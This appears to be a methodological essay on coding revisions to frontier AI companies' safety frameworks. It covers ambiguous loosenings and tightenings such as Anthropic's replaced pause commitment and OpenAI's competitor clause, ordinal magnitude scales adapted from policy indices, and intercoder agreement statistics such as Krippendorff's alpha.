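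The better main method is to compare each version with the previous one, because developers' accounts of their revisions, and the legal duties to explain them, cover one revision at a time. This method also captures interim changes. Comparing only versions 2.0 and 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, for example, would miss the looser wording on monitoring that was in force for almost seven months in between.

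The drawback of comparing each version with the previous one is that the count depends on how often a developer revises. If a developer lengthened an interval from six months to twelve in six one-month steps, the coder would record six loosenings, but only one if the developer made the same change in a single revision. A second column in the coding sheet, comparing each commitment with the first version that contained it, would show the same total change in both cases.

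## Changes whose direction is ambiguous

For most revised clauses, one wording clearly leaves the developer freer than the other, so the coder can label the direction without much argument. The harder cases have different causes, and the cause affects which label fits:

- The developer makes a clause stricter in one respect and weaker in another.
- It drops one instrument, such as a promise to pause, and introduces a different one, such as a regular report.
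- It makes a duty depend on what competitors do.
- It replaces a precise rule that demanded little with a vague rule that covers more.
- It adds a clause that gives it new discretion.

When a change points both ways, Zhu's rule is to label the commitment as weakened and flag it as mixed. He flagged 54 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, which is enough to affect his main finding on direction.

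### Meta's rule for high-risk models

In version 1.1 of Meta's framework, the instruction for a model at the "high" risk threshold was "Do not release". Meta promised not to release such a model externally and had to implement mitigations to reduce the risk to moderate. In version 2, the instruction is "Deploy with mitigations". Meta may deploy the model if it has "strong additional evidence" that the mitigations can withstand adversarial attacks and reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

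Zhu labelled this a loosening and flagged it as mixed, apparently because Meta dropped a ban but added a standard of evidence. Whether the change both loosens and tightens the framework depends on what the earlier text meant.

If "Do not release" was final for any model that had reached the threshold, the change is a loosening, because version 2 allows releases that version 1.1 ruled out and the new standard of evidence applies only to those releases. If Meta could already release such a model once mitigations had lowered the risk to moderate, which would explain why the framework required mitigations, the change is a tightening, because version 2 adds a condition to releases that were already allowed. The clause is flagged because the old text is unclear, not because the change is mixed on either reading.

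Loosening seems the better label. The earlier instruction and the sentence explaining it are both flat prohibitions, and Meta presents the new instruction in its change log as a change of measure. But the coder should write down which reading the label depends on, because a second coder using the other reading would reach the opposite result from the same two passages.

Google DeepMind's switch from "large scale" to "high-risk" internal deployments is a clearer example of a mixed change, because under any interpretation it strengthens the framework in some ways and weakens it in others.

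### xAI's honesty threshold

xAI's framework of December 2025 had a numerical condition for deploying a system: it had to be dishonest in fewer than one in two cases on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie. xAI also planned to add thresholds based on other benchmarks. In June 2026 it replaced this passage with "a systemic risk acceptance criteria", which it applies to every risk it identifies, with a margin of security. Zhu labelled the change a loosening and did not flag it as mixed.

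The old rule was very lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would have passed, but an outsider who ran the benchmark could show that xAI had broken the rule. The new rule covers far more, but xAI decides what is acceptable. A model could now comply despite lying in 60% of cases if xAI accepted the risk, or fail despite lying in only 40% because of some other danger.

As written, each rule forbids something that the other allows, so the change is mixed. However, what the new rule forbids depends entirely on xAI's own judgement, and under the earlier default for lost precision, a vaguer rule counts as looser when the developer keeps that judgement for itself. Zhu's label is right, but it doesn't show the new rule's wider coverage. Separate rows for the lost number and the new general criteria would show both changes.

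### OpenAI's clause on competitors' safeguards

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, quotes the conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim. The 2023 version had no such clause.

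A coder could label this clause an addition, because it has no obvious predecessor, or even a tightening, because its conditions contain new duties such as the public acknowledgement. Zhu coded it as a loosening of an existing commitment, and comparing what OpenAI may do under each version shows why. OpenAI may still do everything it could do before, and it may now also lower its safeguards in some circumstances. The conditions apply only if a company uses the exception, so they limit the loosening but don't make the change a tightening.

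A codebook should therefore require coders to attach a new exception to the duty it limits and label that duty. If coders recorded exceptions as additions, a developer could weaken its whole framework with new clauses, and none of them would count as a loosening.

Before applying this rule, the coder must check that the exception is new. Zhu labels the provision on competitors' models in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework a loosening and writes that version 2.0 had no such provision. But Williams and colleagues date the idea to version 2.0, in which Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company removed that sentence in version 3.0. Both accounts may be accurate, since Zhu refers specifically to deployment decisions. In that case, though, the revision replaced a broad exception with narrower ones,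 so the coder should compare the old and new exceptions before calling the result a loosening.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's revision from version 2.2 to version 3.0 is ambiguous for two of these reasons. The company replaced its promise to pause training partly with new instruments and partly with a delay that depends on competitors.

The new instruments are the Frontier Safety Roadmap and the Risk Reports. The Roadmap lists goals for improving Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic must maintain it and promises to grade its progress in public, but describes the goals as "not hard commitments". In the Risk Reports, Anthropic must assess the dangers of its models and explain whether the benefits justify them. If it goes ahead with a high-risk model partly because competitors' models pose similar risks, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it did to encourage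 regulation. When that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

These are real duties, but they cannot replace a pause, because Anthropic could publish a candid report on a dangerous model and keep training it. The tracing rule treats a report and a pause as different kinds of commitment, since a report concerns disclosure and a pause is the consequence of a test result. The coder should give the new instruments their own rows and not count them as making up for the lost promise.

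The counterpart of the pause is the conditional delay. A fair comparison also has to include the exception for competitors in version 2.2.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads | Pause until the required security is in place and sufficient | Delay until Anthropic can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
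| Competitors are close, and all have strong safety measures | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches their level of risk reduction |
| Competitors are close, and the evidence on their safety measures is unclear | Pause | No duty to delay |
| A competitor passes the threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | No duty to delay |

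The third row matters most. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to pause unless it had a reason not to, while version 3.0 requires it to delay only if it has strong evidence about its competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies. The new duties also start later, because they concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

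Judged by the text, this is clearly a loosening, but the immediate loss was smaller than the headline suggests. Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, so the old sentence mainly required it to show that the ASL-3 security standard was sufficient for each new model. The policy would have required more at higher levels, but Anthropic had left the safeguards for those levels largely undefined.

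#### The defence

Anthropic mainly argues that one company cannot control the overall level of risk. If a careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's announcement adds that its tests often left it unsure whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act, and that governments had moved slowly. Some of the higher safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the strictest of its security levels "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels so that compliance was easy, but it says this would have undermined the policy's intent.

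Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the revision at Anthropic, goes further and thinks unilateral pause commitments were never a good idea. He thinks such a policy reduces risk by giving staff ambitious but achievable targets, and he credits the old version with much better defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. But he argues that its targets for later levels were so far out of reach that they distorted planning and put pressure on the company's risk assessments. He accepts that a pause could be right in some circumstances but has little confidence that anyone can define them in advance. He also concedes that the text of version 3.0 does little to ensure that the Risk Reports and the Roadmap will be good.

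#### The criticism

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes future trust and coordination harder, both between companies and with governments. He writes that from now on there are "no commitments, only statements of intent". He also points out that the old exception applied when another developer reached the dangerous thresholds first, whereas Anthropic is now willing to be the first to reach them.

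That last phrase is too sweeping as a description of the text. It fits the goals in the Roadmap, but Anthropic still promises to publish regular Risk Reports and to commission outside reviews of its procedures. Mowshowitz is also more generous than the phrase suggests. He thanks Anthropic for admitting the change before it faced the choice, and he doesn't think it should pause merely because it once said it would. But he thinks a company should face consequences for breaking a promise even when breaking it is the right decision.

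This dispute arises partly because Mowshowitz asks what Anthropic promised and whether it still promises the same, while Karnofsky asks which policy will lead to less risk. A reader could accept all of Karnofsky's argument and still label the change a loosening. Anthropic itself comes close to doing so when it says that the old policy committed it to acceptable levels of risk regardless of what others did, and that it can no longer make such a commitment on its own.

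Mowshowitz and Karnofsky also disagree about the consequences of Anthropic's policy, and no codebook can settle that disagreement. Mowshowitz thinks the policy improved safety because the company treated breaking its commitments as a serious matter, while Karnofsky thinks some of those commitments pushed the company towards worse decisions.

### Binding text or expected risk

A text-based label records whether the new wording allows the developer to do more or less than the old wording did. An effect-based label would record whether the revision makes a catastrophe more or less likely. Most readers care about the effect, but to label it, a coder would have to forecast what the developer would have done under the old text, how competitors will respond, and how effective the safeguards will be.

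Coders would have to assume a lot to label OpenAI's competitor clause by its effect. OpenAI may use the clause only if overall risk would not meaningfully increase, so by its own account the effect should be close to neutral. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could establish that risk would not increase meaningfully. It would need to know what a competitor's model can do and which safeguards protect it, and companies keep some of that information confidential.

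Even with full information, the answer depends on the type of risk. For misuse, the total stays the same only if malicious users know about the competitor's less protected model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the last condition unlikely. For loss of control, every additional unsafe model adds to the danger. If one model carries a 1% chance of such an event, a second could double it. Two coders who interpreted OpenAI's clause the same way could still give it opposite effect labels because they made different assumptions about these risks.

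The clause might also never be used, though it makes the text looser either way. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, OpenAI said that it had to make such safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A company in that position would struggle to "rigorously confirm" that a competitor had fallen short.

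A company's conduct can even move in the opposite direction from the text of its framework. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, and that the company described the delay as unrelated to any safety incident. Anthropic had dropped its unconditional promise to pause months earlier. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

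These decisions are some evidence that companies can slow down without a rule that forces them to. They are weak evidence about what Anthropic would do if a delay were long and a competitor were close behind. They also don't change the label for February 2026, because a text-based label depends on what outsiders could hold the company to, and they can hold it to less under version 3.0.

A codebook should therefore use text-based labels and record the developer's reasons, along with any evidence of effects, in a separate column. A second coder can check a text-based label by comparing the old and new passages, but would have to repeat a forecast to check an effect-based label. Readers may, however, take "loosening" to mean "more dangerous", so anyone who publishes the counts should state next to them that the labels do not measure risk.

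### Four ways to code a mixed change

Text-based coding still leaves the mixed changes. Zhu's rule of counting them all as loosenings gives every change a direction and prevents a developer from hiding a dropped protection behind a new one. It is also lopsided, since a clause with one trivial loosening and one major tightening still counts as a loosening. Of the 230 changes that Zhu counts as loosenings, 53 carry the mixed flag, so nearly a quarter of the total contains some tightening. (The 54th flagged change seems to have another label, contrary to the rule.)

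With a separate "mixed" label, coders don't have to decide which part of a change matters more. By that method, Zhu's 306 changes consist of 177 loosenings (58%), 54 mixed changes (18%) and 75 tightenings (25%). But coders may use "mixed" for any clause they find difficult. They would then apply it to Meta's clause, even though the problem there is that the earlier text is unclear. A coder who applies the label should have to name one kind of conduct that only the old wording forbids and one that only the new wording forbids.

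Splitting the unit means giving each direction its own row. This works well only when the coder can separate the two requirements, as with the number xAI removed and the general criteria it added. Meta's standard of evidence has no purpose without the permission to deploy, so under the stricter reading of the old text, a separate row for it would record a tightening that restricts nothing. Splitting also increases the number of changes, which gives complicated clauses more weight in the total.

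The last option is to report lower and upper bounds on the share of loosenings. Counting every mixed change as a tightening gives the lowest share, and counting every one as a loosening gives the highest. The table shows how each option affects Zhu's result. The first two rows are his figures, and the others are calculated from his counts. The row for splitting assumes that each mixed change yields exactly one loosening and one tightening.

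| Treatment of mixed changes | Loosenings | Changes counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as loosenings, with Zhu's labels | 230 | 306 | 75% |
| Leave out | 177 | 252 | 70% |
| Split each into two | 231 | 360 | 64% |
| Count as tightenings | 177 | 306 | 58% |

Loosenings are the majority in every row, so Zhu's conclusion about direction does not depend on his rule, but the size of the majority does. The choice of rule alone moves his figure from 58% to 75%, so his 95% confidence interval of 70% to 80% makes the result look more exact than it is.

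It is best to split a change when its two requirements can stand alone, give it a separate "mixed" label when they cannot, and publish the bounds with any total. Zhu's rule is still a useful tie-breaker for anyone who needs a single direction for each row, and it can be undone because he kept the flags.

### Whether additions count as tightenings

Zhu's figure of 75% for loosenings leaves out the 173 commitments that appear only in the later version of a framework. If all of them counted as tightenings, loosenings would fall to 48% of changes (230 of about 479).

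There is a good argument for counting added commitments as tightenings, since a new duty rules out conduct that the old framework allowed. Zhu's treatment is also uneven, because he counts a removed commitment as a loosening but gives an added one no direction. If a developer deleted ten promises and wrote ten new ones of equal force on other subjects, his method would count 100% of the changes with a direction as loosenings.

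Counting every addition as a tightening would overcorrect. Some additions are only the result of failed matches or, in Naver's case, an incomplete earlier text. Others may put into writing something that the developer already did, or promise only that it "may" do something. The number of additions also reflects how much a developer writes. Meta's 2026 revision alone accounts for 57 of the 173, and it changes the picture more than any other:

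| Revision | Loosening share without additions | With additions as tightenings |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 46% (11 of 24) | 14% (11 of 81) |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 93% (56 of 60) | 65% (56 of 86) |
| All twelve revisions | 75% (230 of 306) | 48% (230 of about 479) |
| All except Meta's | 78% (219 of 282) | 55% (219 of 398) |

If every addition counts as a tightening, loosenings fall below half only when Meta's revision, a long document, is included.

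A fairer test of Zhu's uneven treatment is to exclude removals and the few relocations as well as additions, and count only commitments that survived in changed form. Zhu gives this breakdown for the eight revisions that came with a developer's account. In those, 148 surviving commitments became weaker and 54 became stronger, with mixed changes still counted as loosenings. Loosenings therefore made up 73% of the changes, compared with 78% when removals and relocations are included. On this comparison, developers weakened most of the surviving commitments they changed, regardless of how additions are scored.

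The coder should report the total number of additions next to the share of loosenings, and sort the additions by what they do. A new duty worded with "will" or "must" tightens the framework as a whole. A new statement that the developer "may" take some precaution restricts the developer very little and belongs in a separate group. The coder should record a new exception with the duty it limits rather than count it as an addition.

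## Adding magnitude: ordinal scales from policy stringency indices

In August 2025, xAI narrowed the group of red teams that might see its unredacted publications from "qualified" to "vetted and qualified". In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause training with a delay that depends on its competitors. A simple count scores each of these loosenings as one.

The labels treat small and large changes alike because comparing the conduct that each wording allows shows only which wording is looser. A change that newly allows one minor kind of conduct is labeled a loosening, and so is a change that newly allows a hundred serious kinds. To record the size of a change, the coder needs a second column and a rule for filling it in.

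Public policy researchers have built such rules in two ways. Some score how strict a policy is at each date and subtract one score from the other. Others code each change directly.

### Scoring levels and subtracting

The Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker recorded the pandemic policies of 185 countries and territories for every day from 2020 to 2022. As Hale, Petherick and colleagues (2023), in *Variation in government responses to COVID-19*, explain, most of its 25 indicators are ordinal scales, which put policies in order of strictness without establishing how far apart they are. Each point on a scale has a written description, or anchor. The anchors for school closing are:

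- 0: schools are open, with little or no difference from before the pandemic;
- 1: all year groups attend in person, but with significant safety measures;
- 2: some levels of schooling are closed and others still have some teaching in person;
- 3: no students attend in person at any level.

The scales have different lengths, so the tracker converts each score to a number between 0 and 100:

I = 100 × (v − 0.5 × (F − f)) / N

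Here v is the recorded level and N is the highest level on the scale. F is 1 if the indicator distinguishes general policies from those limited to certain regions, and 0 if it doesn't. For indicators that make the distinction, f is 1 for a general policy and 0 for a regional one. If there is no policy, the score is zero.

Suppose a country closes all its secondary schools but keeps its primary schools open. Then v is 2, N is 3, and F and f are both 1, so the score is 100 × 2/3 = 66.7. If the government later limits the closure to one region, f falls to 0 and the score becomes 100 × 1.5/3 = 50, a change of 50 − 66.7 = −16.7. Without the half-step for geography, the score would have stayed at 66.7.

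Anchors sometimes need revision. Level 1 for schools originally meant that the government recommended closing them. In November 2020, the team widened it to cover schools that stayed open but operated very differently, and edited the existing data to match. Otherwise, some countries would have seemed to change policy on the day the definition changed.

The tracker's reliability checks show that written anchors don't guarantee agreement. A second person reviewed 66% of the data points, and reviewers amended 18% of the total. In a separate check, Hale and colleagues found that two volunteers who had independently coded the same policy agreed 66.5% of the time. Most of these duplicates were accidental. Volunteers had entered 29,088 data points in the wrong part of the database, and others later coded the same policies in the right place. The team deliberately commissioned only 628 duplicates.

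Agreement in two out of three cases is low for scales with so few points, and the figure is not corrected for chance agreement. However, the volunteers also had to find out what each government's policy was, so some probably disagreed because they had read different sources. Coders of safety frameworks start from the same two passages, which should make agreement easier.

The OECD's Environmental Policy Stringency index also scores levels, on a scale from 0 to 6. It sets many of its scale points from the distribution of policies across countries, so a pollution tax scores high if it is high compared with other countries' taxes. Written anchors would suit safety frameworks better because, with only twelve developers, one company's revision could move scale points set this way and change the scores of companies that had revised nothing.

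Scoring levels, like the rubric of Stelling and colleagues, also misses any change outside the indicators that the researchers chose in advance.

### Coding each change

Databases of financial regulation usually record changes. The International Monetary Fund's integrated Macroprudential Policy database, or iMaPP, covers rules meant to protect the financial system as a whole, such as limits on mortgage lending. *Digging Deeper* (Alam, Alter and colleagues, 2019) describes how the database codes 17 kinds of instrument in 134 countries. Each month, an instrument gets +1 if the authorities tightened it, −1 if they loosened it and 0 if they did nothing. The team included only actions that they could confirm in official documents. This confirms that an action took place, but two coders could still give it different signs.

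iMaPP therefore has the same weakness as the three labels. Alam and colleagues warn that a large movement in the index need not mean a large change in policy, because a regulator may adjust one instrument often and slightly and another rarely but heavily. They kept the simple coding because countries design their instruments so differently that the numbers in the regulations are often not comparable. Safety frameworks present the same difficulty, since no common unit covers a testing interval, a pause and a security standard.

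iMaPP also records numerical values for one instrument, the loan-to-value limit, which caps a mortgage as a share of the property's price. Among the 36 economies whose average limit was below 100% at the end of 2016, the averages ranged from 47% to 95%. These figures make it possible to estimate how much the size of a change matters. When regulators lowered the limit by less than 10 percentage points, each point reduced household credit growth by an estimated 0.7 percentage points or so over a year. For cuts of 10 to 25 points, the estimated effect was about 0.4 per point. At those rates, a 5-point cut lowers credit growth by 3.5 points and a 20-point cut lowers it by 8, but iMaPP's index codes both as +1.

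The averages also needed a value for "no rule". Suppose a country limits mortgages on luxury houses to 70% and then introduces an 80% limit for other houses. The average of the existing limits rises from 70% to 75%, which looks like a loosening although the regulator has added a restriction. Alam and colleagues counted a missing limit as 100%, so the average falls from 85% to 75%. A scale for safety frameworks similarly needs a point for "no mention" so that the coder can measure the size of an addition or a removal.

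*Macroprudential regulation in the European Union in 1995-2014* (Budnik and Kleibl, 2018) introduced the European Central Bank's Macroprudential Policies Evaluation Database (MaPPED), which covers the 28 countries that were then EU members. MaPPED follows each instrument through its "life-cycle" and tags actions as tightening, loosening or ambiguous in effect. The ambiguous tag keeps unclear cases from counting towards either direction, but these tags, like iMaPP's signs, don't show how large a change is.

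### Separating direction from magnitude

The closest precedent for a framework codebook is DEMIG POLICY, a database of 6,505 changes to migration policy in 45 countries. *Conceptualizing and measuring migration policy change* (de Haas, Natter and Vezzoli, 2015) explains that the database records direction and magnitude in separate columns. For direction, coders enter +1 if a measure restricts the rights of the migrants it targets and −1 if it extends them. They decide using five criteria, such as whether the measure makes a procedure more complicated or gives migrants more choices.

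Magnitude runs from 1 to 4. It depends on whether the measure affects an entire category of migrants or only part of one, and on whether it introduces or removes a policy instrument, which counts as a fundamental change, or only modifies an existing one.

| | Modifies an instrument | Introduces or removes an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Affects part of a category | 1, fine-tuning | 3, mid-level |
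| Affects the whole category | 2, minor | 4, major |

India's decision to require seven years' residence instead of five before citizens' spouses could naturalise scores 1. The United States' 1986 programme to legalise irregular migrants scores 4 because it opened a new route for an entire category of migrants.

The coders ignored what they knew about a measure's later effects. Germany's 1961 agreement to recruit workers from Turkey scores only 3 because it covered low-skilled workers from one country, even though it appears to have had a huge effect on migration. De Haas and colleagues wanted to use the database to study the effects of policies, and they could not have done so fairly if those effects had influenced the scores. Coders of safety frameworks should follow the same rule. Otherwise, they might rate the loosening of a clause as a major change because an accident followed.

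One person coded the whole database and two team members reviewed it. They discussed difficult cases and recorded their decisions, and an expert on each country checked that country's data. This process probably improved consistency, but de Haas and colleagues report no measure of agreement, and reviewers who can see the first coder's answer are less likely to disagree with it than people who code independently.

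The direction code 0 is also ambiguous, because it doesn't always mean that nothing changed. DEMIG POLICY uses it when a country introduces a selection system too different from the old one to compare, and when the effect on rights can't be assessed. A framework codebook should give such changes a separate code.

A larger problem is that the magnitude table, when applied to frameworks, can give the same score to changes of very different importance. The coder first decides whether a change affects everything the framework covers or only some models, risks or people. xAI's added adjective modifies an existing commitment and affects only some red teams, so it scores 1. Microsoft's change from a discussion every six months to one every twelve modifies a commitment about the entire framework, so it scores 2. Anthropic's promise to pause covered only some of its models, and its counterpart is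 the conditional delay. On a literal reading, Anthropic modified an existing instrument that affects part of a category, so this change also scores 1.

If the coder had found no counterpart and recorded the pause as removed, the score would have been 3. The score should not depend so heavily on whether part of the clause survives. One remedy is to also count a change as fundamental when the developer no longer has to do what it promised in the main situation the clause was written for. This would give the pause a 3 and leave xAI's adjective change at 1. Anthropic wrote the pause for a model that was ready before its security was, and version 3.0 lets the company continue in that situation if it lacks clear evidence about its competitors.

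With this repair, the two questions work for any clause and take little time, but they are still crude. For example, Italy's increase in the maximum detention period for irregular migrants from 60 days to 180 counts as minor because detention already existed. An anchored scale is worth writing for commitments that appear in many frameworks and matter to many readers.

### A five-point scale for outside testing of safeguards

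A developer that tests its own safeguards has an interest in finding that they work. The following scale measures how firmly a framework commits the developer to having outsiders test them. Its middle points follow Zhu's ladder of obligation.

| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 0 | The framework gives outsiders no role in testing safeguards |
| 1 | The developer "may" or "could" have outsiders test them, or will "consider" it |
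| 2 | The developer "intends", "aims" or "expects" to have outsiders test them |
| 3 | The developer "will" or "must" have outsiders test them, or states in the present tense that outsiders do so |
| 4 | As for 3, and the framework names an independent tester and promises to publish the results |

The coder gives the highest score whose conditions the text meets in full. A firm promise that names the tester but doesn't mention publication scores 3. A promise to arrange tests only "if deemed necessary" scores 1, because the developer decides whether they happen. Testing by the developer's own staff scores 0, however thorough it is. The codebook also needs to define "independent" so that a company the developer pays can qualify but a subsidiary can't. A published summary of the results is enough to meet the publication condition for 4.

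xAI's revision of 2025 is a good test. Zhu compared the draft framework of February with the version of August and recorded 17 loosenings, 10 tightenings and 7 additions. One of the loosenings concerns the promise to have external red teams test xAI's safeguards. Zhu matched it with a sentence in the August text and labelled it weakened because of a change of actor.

The February text scores 3 on the most natural reading. It can't score 4 because the commitment was to external red teams in general. The text is hard to score because xAI wrote "would", which Zhu's ladder omits. In a draft, "would" most plausibly describes what the company will do once it adopts the policy, so it belongs with "will". A stricter coder could treat it as a statement of intention and give the text a 2.

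The August text scores 0 because xAI had dropped the outsiders' role in testing. The company still mentioned external red teams, but as possible readers of its unredacted publications. Zhu ruled that the "may also provide" sentence is a separate commitment about disclosure. A coder who overlooked that ruling might read the sentence as suggesting that outsiders may test the safeguards, and score the August text 1.

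| February score | August text scores 0 | August text scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 ("would" as a firm commitment) | −3 | −2 |
| 2 ("would" as an intention) | −2 | −1 |

All four combinations show a loosening, but its size ranges from one point to three. The best-supported result is a fall from 3 to 0. Two coders could agree on the direction of the change and still differ by two points on its size, so magnitude needs its own test of agreement, with a statistic that gives larger disagreements more weight.

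A scale can also miss a change altogether. On any disclosure scale of this length, "qualified" and "vetted and qualified" red teams would almost certainly get the same score, although xAI had narrowed who might see its documents. The coder should therefore decide direction first, by comparing the two passages, and add the scores afterwards. They would then record xAI's addition of "vetted" as a loosening of less than one point, not as a neutral change.

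### Objections to scoring magnitude

The steps on these scales differ in size. Moving from 0 to 1 adds a "may" that hardly restricts the developer, while moving from 2 to 3 turns an intention into a promise that outsiders can check. Subtracting scores treats the two steps as equal, as does the Oxford formula, which spaces the levels evenly. The mortgage figures show how wrong that assumption can be. A cut four times as large had little more than twice the effect, even though percentage points, unlike ordinal scores, are equal units.

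The coder can avoid most of this problem by writing "3 to 0" in the coding sheet instead of "−3". Order alone is enough to establish, for example, that a fall from 3 to 0 is larger than a fall from 3 to 1, because it includes the smaller fall and goes further. But order doesn't establish whether a fall from 3 to 1 is larger than one from 2 to 0, so a codebook should leave such pairs unranked.

Scales also can't record changes beyond their highest and lowest scores. A developer that already scores 4 could promise a second independent tester without gaining a point. xAI could not fall any further on outside testing after August 2025 because its score was already 0. A reader who looked only at changes in scores could conclude that a company that stayed at 0 was more reliable than one that fell from 4 to 3. Recording the scores before and after each revision shows where each company started.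 If many developers reach the top score, researchers can add a point above it, but they must then rescore the older texts, as the Oxford team did for schools.

Averages cause more trouble. Suppose one developer scores 0 on outside testing and 4 on security, and another scores 2 on both, using similar scales. Both average 2, although the first has a very firm commitment on security and none on outside testing, while the second has only stated intentions in both areas. The tie also depends on the numbers assigned to the points. If the top point were 8 instead of 4, the order of the points would be the same, but the first developer would average 4 and the second would still average 2.

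Hale and colleagues defend the simple averages in their indices as transparent and easy to interpret, and argue that combining several indicators reduces the effect of an error in any one of them. They concede that such measures can leave out important information. Their defence is reasonable for a tracker that has to summarise a government's pandemic response in one figure, but a coder who wants to know how much one clause changed does not need an average and can report every change with its two scores.

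Weights remain a problem even without averages, because the five-point scale puts the strength of the promise ahead of who does the testing and whether the results are published. A developer that "may" ask a named institute to test its safeguards and publish the results scores 1, while one that "will" use an unnamed contractor and keep the results secret scores 3. Some readers would reverse that order. DEMIG POLICY makes a similar choice when it ranks a new instrument for a few migrants above a modified instrument for all of them. Equal weights are also a choice, as Alam and colleagues acknowledge. Their average gives a limit on a small group of loans as much influence as one that affects most borrowers. They would have preferred to weight each limit by its share of the market, but many countries lack the data.

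No comparable data could settle how much weight publication should get relative to a firmly worded promise. The coder can make the choice of weights reversible by recording the strength of the promise, the tester and publication in three separate columns and calculating the score from them. A reader who cares most about publication can then rescore every framework without rereading the documents.

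## Measuring agreement between coders

In the last step of coding, a second person independently labels the same changes. Comparing the two sets of labels shows how often the coders agree, but some of that agreement could be due to chance.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of units that both coders gave the same label. It is easy to understand, but it overstates the coders' reliability when one label is very common. If 95% of the changes in a sample are material, someone who writes "material" on every row without reading anything will agree with a careful coder about 95% of the time.

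Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the raw agreement. P_e is the agreement expected if each coder had assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement to expect by chance. Alpha pools the coders' labels to work out D_e, whereas kappa keeps each coder's habits separate. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, shows that alpha also works with more than two coders, with missing labels and with labels that have an order. For two coders, two labels and no missing data, it reduces to

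α = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₁ × n₂)

Here d is the number of units on which the coders disagree, n is the total number of labels (twice the number of units), and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of times the coders used each label. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers agree on six of ten items, but alpha is only 0.095.

### Two samples with 93% agreement

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 changes is material. The table shows two possible results.

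| | Mostly material | Evenly divided |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders say "material" | 90 | 47 |
| Both say "not material" | 3 | 46 |
| They disagree | 7 | 7 |
| Raw agreement | 93% | 93% |
| Times they used "material" and "not material" | 187 and 13 | 101 and 99 |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 12% | 50% |
| Alpha | 0.43 | 0.86 |

In the first sample, alpha is 1 − (199 × 7) / (187 × 13) = 0.43. In the second, it is 1 − (199 × 7) / (101 × 99) = 0.86. Kappa is almost the same, at 0.42 and 0.86, if the seven disagreements split four to three between the coders.

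Two coders who each mislabel 3.6% of changes at random would be expected to produce either column, depending on whether about 3 or about 49 of the 100 changes were really immaterial, so the coders may have been no more careful in the second sample. Researchers call this effect of a very common label the prevalence problem, and some treat the low figure as a flaw in the statistic.

But the low figure is informative. In the first sample, each coder would correctly mark about three changes as "not material" and wrongly mark another three or four, so more than half of those labels would be wrong. In the second sample, about 4% would be wrong. A reader can trust the label "material" in both samples, but "not material" only in the second.

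Zhu's study has an example close to the first column. He had a language model relabel the 249 rows that were disputed in repeat runs of his coding, without showing it his codes. On materiality, the new labels matched his in 93% of rows, but alpha was 0.43. Zhu attributes the low alpha to high chance agreement, since 93% of the rows were material. That is correct, but the "not material" labels were also unreliable. Only about 17 rows can have had that label, and Zhu changed eight of them to "material" when he reviewed the disagreements.

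These were the hardest rows in his corpus, so the figure doesn't apply to the whole coding sheet. It is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.64, because it depends on so few immaterial rows. On the same 249 rows, raw agreement about the outcome (retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added) was lower, at 83%, but alpha was higher, at 0.78, because the labels were spread over more categories and the coders were less likely to match by chance.

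Coders should therefore publish the full table of labels along with alpha. If both coders call all 100 changes material, alpha is undefined, because the expected disagreement is zero and the formula divides by it. The coders agree perfectly, but the sample can't show whether they would recognise an immaterial change.

### The 0.667 and 0.80 conventions

Krippendorff usually advises relying on labels with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. Many researchers treat these figures as pass marks, although no theorem supports them. A suitable minimum depends on how much harm a wrong label would do. An alpha of 0.70 may be enough to estimate roughly how many changes were loosenings, but a regulator who wants to question a company about one clause should read the clause itself rather than rely on its label.

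Grimmer, King and Superti (2015), in *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, object to improving the coding until a coefficient reaches what they call an arbitrary threshold. Researchers then settle the remaining disagreements arbitrarily and ignore them in the analysis, which can severely bias the results. This routine also encourages coders to keep drawing new samples until one passes. The coefficient they publish is then partly luck, so they should report every test they ran.

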